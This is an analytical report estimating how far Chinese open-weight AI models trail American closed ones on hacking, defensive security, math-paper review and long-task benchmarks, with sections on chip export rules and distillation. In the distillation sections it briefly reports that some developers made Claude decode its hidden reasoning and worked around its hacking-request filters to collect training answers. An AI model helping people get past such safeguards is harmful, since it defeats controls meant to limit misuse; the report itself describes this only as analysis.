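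The size of the gap also depends a lot on which American models K3 is compared with. The institutes gave an average for the leading ones without naming them. In CAISI's evaluation two weeks earlier, American scores on ExploitBench ranged from 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 57.2 for Mythos Preview. K3 is about 6 points behind Opus 4.8, or perhaps 9, since GLM-5.2's score rose by 3 points between the two tests and the settings probably changed a little. That is a modest deficit, but K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 scores in Moonshot's launch table. K3 also scored below GPT-5.5, which came out in April, so it was at least three months behind on this test.

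### The hacking lag in months

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have undergone more hacking tests than K3. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, based on those two models. The institute's earlier figure of 6 to 10 months covered open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

UK AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each on a narrow skill. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security knowledge, and the hardest eight need an expert with ten or more years of experience. Every model got five attempts at each task. The second was a small set of simulated networks, including The Last Ones, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack unaided. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 comes from its item response theory estimate, fitted to results on its own hacking challenges,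 ExploitBench and two older benchmarks.

| Tester and test | Chinese model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, combined hacking ability | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| UK AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
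| UK AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | not named | 6–7 months |

CAISI and UK AISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on largely different tests, which makes the four-month figure fairly credible. However, GLM-5.2 could be level with Opus 4.6 or somewhat behind it. On CAISI's hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39 and Opus 4.6 scored 46. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the 7-point gap is only about 1.6 times its own standard error.

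The low end of UK AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months comes from the short tasks and the high end from the networks. V4 Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside that range. It got less far than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't at the hacking frontier even when Anthropic released it. The range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are few networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

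GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier in hacking, a shorter lag than the six months CAISI estimated overall. Yet hacking was one of its worst subjects when measured in points. On CAISI's challenges it scored 31 points below GPT-5.5, but that model was only about two months old, so the gap had opened too recently to affect the lag. UK AISI described Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, as some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023. It warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match those jumps.

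There is little later evidence. On 16 October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its hacking index, was six to seven months behind closed models. That puts it level with closed models from mid-March to mid-April, so it isn't clear whether it had caught up with the April models. The lag is longer than the four months for GLM-5.2, but the tests differ, so the two figures don't establish that the lag grew. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, so K3's zero on the highest level of ExploitBench doesn't mean that open models were still unable to finish an exploit by the autumn.

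UK AISI probably underestimated the Chinese models slightly, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. But a small token budget doesn't seem to have held them back. UK AISI repeated the short-task test on a larger set of 96 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. The Chinese models were also much cheaper on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

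### Defensive security work

Chinese models look much stronger on defensive tasks. In the CTI-REALM benchmark, an agent reads a report about an intrusion, searches system logs for traces of it and writes a rule to detect it. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran 19 open-weight and seven closed models on the benchmark's 50 tasks. Garg works at Averlon, a security company.

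The benchmark normally stops an agent after 70 messages, and an agent that runs out scores zero for the whole task, including stages it had already passed. DeepSeek V4 Flash ran out on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a higher limit it ran out on none, and its overall score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. With the limit at 300, the best overall scores were:

| Model | Weights | Score (0 to 1) | Cost of the run |
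|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | 0.74 | $2 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 0.72 | $32 |
| Grok 4.6 | Closed | 0.71 | $28 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 0.70 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 0.69 | $50 |

Garg and colleagues claim only parity with closed models. GLM-5.3-Flash's score of 0.74 combines a run at a lower message limit with reruns of the two tasks it hadn't finished. A complete run at 300 messages scored 0.70, which would have put it third. The study left out GPT-6, which OpenAI had released in September, so the closed models it tested were no longer the newest.

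The benchmark's scoring of individual stages favoured open models. In one stage, the agent must identify which known attack techniques the intruders used. The benchmark searches everything the model writes, including its reasoning, for the right technique and doesn't penalise wrong guesses. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning of its GPT-5.6 models, so the scorer can't find a technique that appears only there. Another stage counts as passed if at least two of the agent's searches return results, which penalises a model that needs only one. Garg and colleagues instead scored what the agent finally submitted, and the three GPT-5.6 models then scored 0.23 to 0.36 higher on the attack-technique stage.

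On the new measures, the median closed model overtook the median open-weight one at both stages. But the open-weight group includes small or older models from American and European developers, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Eleven of the 19 are Chinese, and taking their medians separately from the published results gives a different picture:

| Stage | Measure | Closed | All open-weight | Chinese open-weight |
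|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the techniques | Old | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| | New | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Searching the logs | Old | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| | New | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing the detection query | Old | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| | New | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Writing the general rule | Old | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| | New | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

On the better measures, the Chinese models lose their large leads in naming techniques and searching logs but don't fall far behind. The median Chinese model is level with the median closed one on two of these stages and trails by 0.04 and 0.07 on the others. The best open-weight and best closed models differ by at most 0.04 on each of the new measures.

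The medians depend heavily on which models the researchers included, and the closed group also includes a weak model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each reported score is based on only one attempt at each task, and a panel of three open-weight models, two of them Chinese, judged some of the marks. Removing GLM-5.3-Flash from the panel didn't change GLM-5.3-Flash's overall score.

### Finding mistakes in mathematics papers

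Developers' charts also rarely cover the skill of reviewing someone else's work. K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from an AI university in Abu Dhabi, includes a test of this called MathErrataBench, which is like a code-review test but uses mathematics papers instead of software. The model reads a draft paper and lists its errors. K2 Team used 200 papers, mainly on numerical analysis, with 717 known errors, most of which the authors had corrected in later versions. The errors include broken proof steps and theorems that are stronger than their proofs support. An error is serious if fixing it would take an essentially new proof, or if it can't be fixed without a major loss.

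| Model | All errors found (%) | Serious errors found (%) | Found and described exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4 | 95.7 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1 | 83.0 | 22.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8 | 80.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 | 26.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5 | 89.4 | 25.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 48.8 | 68.1 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.5 | 57.4 | 13.8 |

The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, is 26 points behind the best closed model, GPT-6 Astra. It is within 3 points of the next three closed models, a difference that chance could easily produce. GLM-5.3 found 42 of the 47 serious errors, more than any model except Astra, which found 45.

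Some of Astra's lead comes from the scoring, which doesn't penalize models for reporting extra errors. Astra reported about 15 errors per paper, while the others reported 2 to 7, so it had more chances to match a known error. The judge matched its roughly 3,000 reports to 555 known errors. The unmatched reports aren't necessarily wrong, since the list of known errors is incomplete. Longer lists can't explain the whole lead, though, because Astra also led Opus 5.5 by 42.0% to 30.1% on exact descriptions, which are harder to get right by simply reporting more errors.

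The near-tie below Astra may overstate GLM-5.3's relative performance. K2 Team ran GLM-5.3 and K3 at their maximum reasoning settings but GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 at medium, and those two might have found more errors with more effort. The corrected papers are also public, so some of them could have been in a model's training data. The test can't show which models, if any, benefited.

### Long tasks

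METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates models' time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR gives each model six attempts at every task in a collection of software, machine-learning and security problems. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, much like CAISI's but with human working time in place of difficulty, and finds the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

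In November 2025, METR estimated that Kimi K2 Thinking roughly matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of 59 minutes and had come out more than eight months before the Kimi model. GPT-5, then three months old, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. A few months earlier, METR had found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of working on their own as the best models of late 2024, a lag of about six months.

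As of early September 2026, METR's log listed no Chinese model after Kimi K2 Thinking, so V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and K3 had no published time horizon. The log's most recent entry was for Mythos Preview in May. METR doesn't aim for complete coverage, and some American models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, were missing too.

The November estimate is also imprecise. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, notes that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, and argues that this is far too few to compare open with closed models or China with the United States. At a 50% success rate, a sample of 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 points. The critique gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. Its horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of those that take two to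 four hours.

METR has since expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Even so, it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, which makes the newest American models hard to measure. METR could still match a Chinese model with a shorter horizon to an older closed model.

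## Computing power, distillation and release dates

The lags that testers measured in 2026 may grow because Chinese developers are losing access to American chips and to the outputs of American models.

### Chips and rented data centres

Developers need computing power to run experiments, train the final model and serve customers, so a shortage delays new models and should lengthen the lag behind the frontier. The United States has required licences to export Nvidia's H100 chips to China since 2022. After it also restricted the weaker H20 in April 2025, companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance moved more of their training to rented data centres in Southeast Asia, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*. DeepSeek could keep training in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips.

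In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the rules by agreeing to consider sales of the more powerful H200 to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). In May it tightened them by clarifying that shipping advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company requires a licence even if the company is outside China, according to the trade lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026). But overseas data centres could still legally rent their chips to Chinese companies, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*.

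On 16 November the bureau restricted rentals too. An overseas data centre now needs a licence to give a Chinese-owned company more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

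Chinese developers depend heavily on rented chips, though the exact share is unknown. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips supply about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of the computing power that can train the most advanced models. The newsletter's April estimate of the overall share was over a third. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected the share to be a quarter by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

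The published weights contain evidence of which chips developers used. Before training, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and the way the software generates them depends on how many processor cores each chip has. Traces of these numbers survive training. Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, matched the traces in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies can't export to China. The six include DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that the method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

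The method can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out. The White House has said that Moonshot used servers in Thailand for Kimi K3, according to an interview in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

Computing power was already short before November. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that shortages had repeatedly slowed new models over the past year, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after K3 came out. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese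 AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that China's plentiful electricity can't make up for the missing chips.

So a shortage may have lengthened the lags measured in 2026, but the November rule can't have, because most of those measurements predate it and the data centres' 90 days had not run out by early December.

### Who distilled what

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher, and on the teacher's written reasoning if the student's developer can get it. This saves the developer time and computing power, so it should shorten the lag. But a student distilled from another developer's model has to come after it, because outsiders can't collect the teacher's answers until it is available.

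Anthropic first accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026 of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of illicit Claude copying* (2026). In June it added 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba, as reported in The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026). Its September report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), has much larger counts:

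| Company | Period (2026) | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The exchange counts are a poor measure of how much each company's models improved. Moonshot made the strongest downloadable model of the autumn with less than a sixth of Alibaba's exchanges. Many exchanges also weren't training examples for a student model. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

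Anthropic's attributions rest on its own account records, which outsiders can't check, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

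Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, long after the original R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions. They also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June, at most about six weeks before K3, and the Commerce Department blocked it for part of that time, so its answers could have shaped only the last stage of K3's training. The only distillation attempt involving Fable that Anthropic mentions was by Z.ai.

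### The replies and the countermeasures

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless on 9 September. It argued that companies everywhere use distillation and that American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). Anthropic also regards distillation as legitimate but objects to covert, unauthorised use of it. The ministry's argument addresses whether the practice is fair, but not how much Chinese models gained from it.

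Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP, according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had already denied the charge about K3. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on a large scale (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'*). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that month that K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture.

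American companies are trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic hides Claude's raw reasoning and returns only a coded reference to it, but Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn the reference back into text. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies advise companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. One warning sign the agencies list is heavy use around the clock, which might also describe an independent tester running thousands of tasks. If a company mistook a tester for a distiller, its model would score lower in the tests, and the gap between American and Chinese models would look smaller than it is.

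Anthropic's report found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own models'. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek picked out customers using coding harnesses such as Claude Code. Anyone who ran a benchmark through either company's service could therefore have been testing Claude some of the time. Anthropic doesn't report any benchmark that this rerouting affected, and it can't affect tests on downloaded weights, such as CAISI's tests of V4 Pro.

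The countermeasures seem to be partly working. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but increasingly effective safeguards against distillation helped delay it. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's planned size. Another source told Reuters that Moonshot had also slowed down and had started distilling Google's and Meta's models. If those models are nearly as good as Claude and GPT, blocking distillation of Claude and GPT alone will lengthen the lag only a little.

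### Familiar tasks and hard ones

Distillation should help most with tasks that the teacher model does reliably. If the teacher solves 80% of routine coding tasks, 100 attempts yield 80 correct solutions to learn from. If it solves 5% of research problems, 100 attempts yield five, and the student's developer also has to work out which five are correct. The developer also can't collect answers that the teacher's safeguards block.

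The Decoder suggested distillation as an explanation for the uneven results of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on general tests but scored less than half as high at writing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. The exploit test also ran the American models with their safeguards off, so their scores reflected abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied from the public versions.

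Z.ai's experience fits this explanation. Anthropic says that Z.ai's researchers tried to distil Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because of the safeguards, and collected solutions to hacking challenges from another American company's best model. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model in September, apparently GLM-5.3, about as good as Claude Mythos Preview at building complete exploits. GLM-5.3's hacking may have improved because Z.ai found another model it could distil from, though Z.ai could also have improved it in other ways.

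However, Anthropic's own research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in hacking and biology even when the collected answers contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. If this is true of K3, a shortage of hacking examples explains less of its weakness. Anthropic published no figures with this claim, and it has an interest in presenting distillation as dangerous.

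A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with the distilled answers and one without, and compare their gains on routine tasks and on hard, private ones. No such experiment on Kimi or GLM seems to have been published. Training towards public benchmarks would also produce strong scores on familiar tasks and weak ones on hard tasks, so K3's results could come from either distillation or benchmark training.

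### Models finished long before release

Testers usually measure the lag between public releases, but a closed developer may finish a model months before releasing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 came out 218 days after its training ended, according to SemiAnalysis. For Claude Fable 5, SemiAnalysis gives 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind it, in mid-February 2026.

The time between the dates on which two developers finished equally good models is:

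gap between finishing dates = lag between releases + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. If Fable 5.1's developer had waited 114 days between finishing the model and releasing it, and Moonshot 30, the gap between finishing dates would be 64 + 114 − 30 = 148 days, or nearly five months instead of two. The true gap is probably smaller, because Fable 5.1 was an update and may have needed less testing than Fable 5.

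A growing delay between finishing a frontier model and releasing it would make open models seem to catch up faster than they really do, whereas a constant delay would shorten every measured lag equally and leave the trend unchanged. SemiAnalysis considered this objection to its finding that catch-up times are shrinking, and replied that long delays are not new. Judging by its figures for two models, delays may even have become shorter, which would mean that open models have gained more ground than release dates show. But two models, one with an assumed finishing date, are very thin evidence.

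Holding a model back also keeps it away from distillers. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. If distillation matters as much as the American agencies believe, a longer delay before a model's release would also delay the Chinese models trained on its outputs. Chinese models might then stay two or three months behind the best released models while falling further behind the best unreleased one.

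### Forecasts for 2027

Reuters' sources expect the November rule to cause longer delays. One said GLM-5.5 could slip from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another said the gap between Moonshot's major models, usually six months, could grow to 12 or more if the company lost all access to overseas computing, which would put Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for data centres to rent in Europe.

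Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were just as close to the frontier on its first day. Suppose Moonshot were the only open developer and each of its models matched a closed model that was two months old. With six months between releases, the lag would rise from two months to eight before the next release and average five. With 12 months between releases, it would average eight. In practice, other developers release models between Moonshot's, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro only three months after K3.

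ChinaTalk estimates that every additional 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule actually blocks will set back the country's supply for advanced training by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the forecast's title would therefore require the rule to block about half of the rented computing power. Whether it does depends on enforcement. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, and the Commerce Department could interpret that exemption broadly. It also doesn't yet cover data centres in the United States. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be smaller than the gap in computing power, partly because of distillation.

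DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. If V5 comes close to the frontier, it could show that Chinese developers have a way to train large models without Nvidia, and that the rented chips matter less than they seem to. Huawei would still have to make enough chips.

The most pessimistic figure is in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article whose headline puts the possible lag at "up to nine months". This is a forecast of the maximum lag, and nobody has measured a lag that long on a current general index. Raschka's three-month lag runs from 1 September, so it would reach nine months on 1 June 2027 if no open developer released a better model before then. GLM-5.5 or DeepSeek V5 could prevent that if Z.ai or DeepSeek published the weights.
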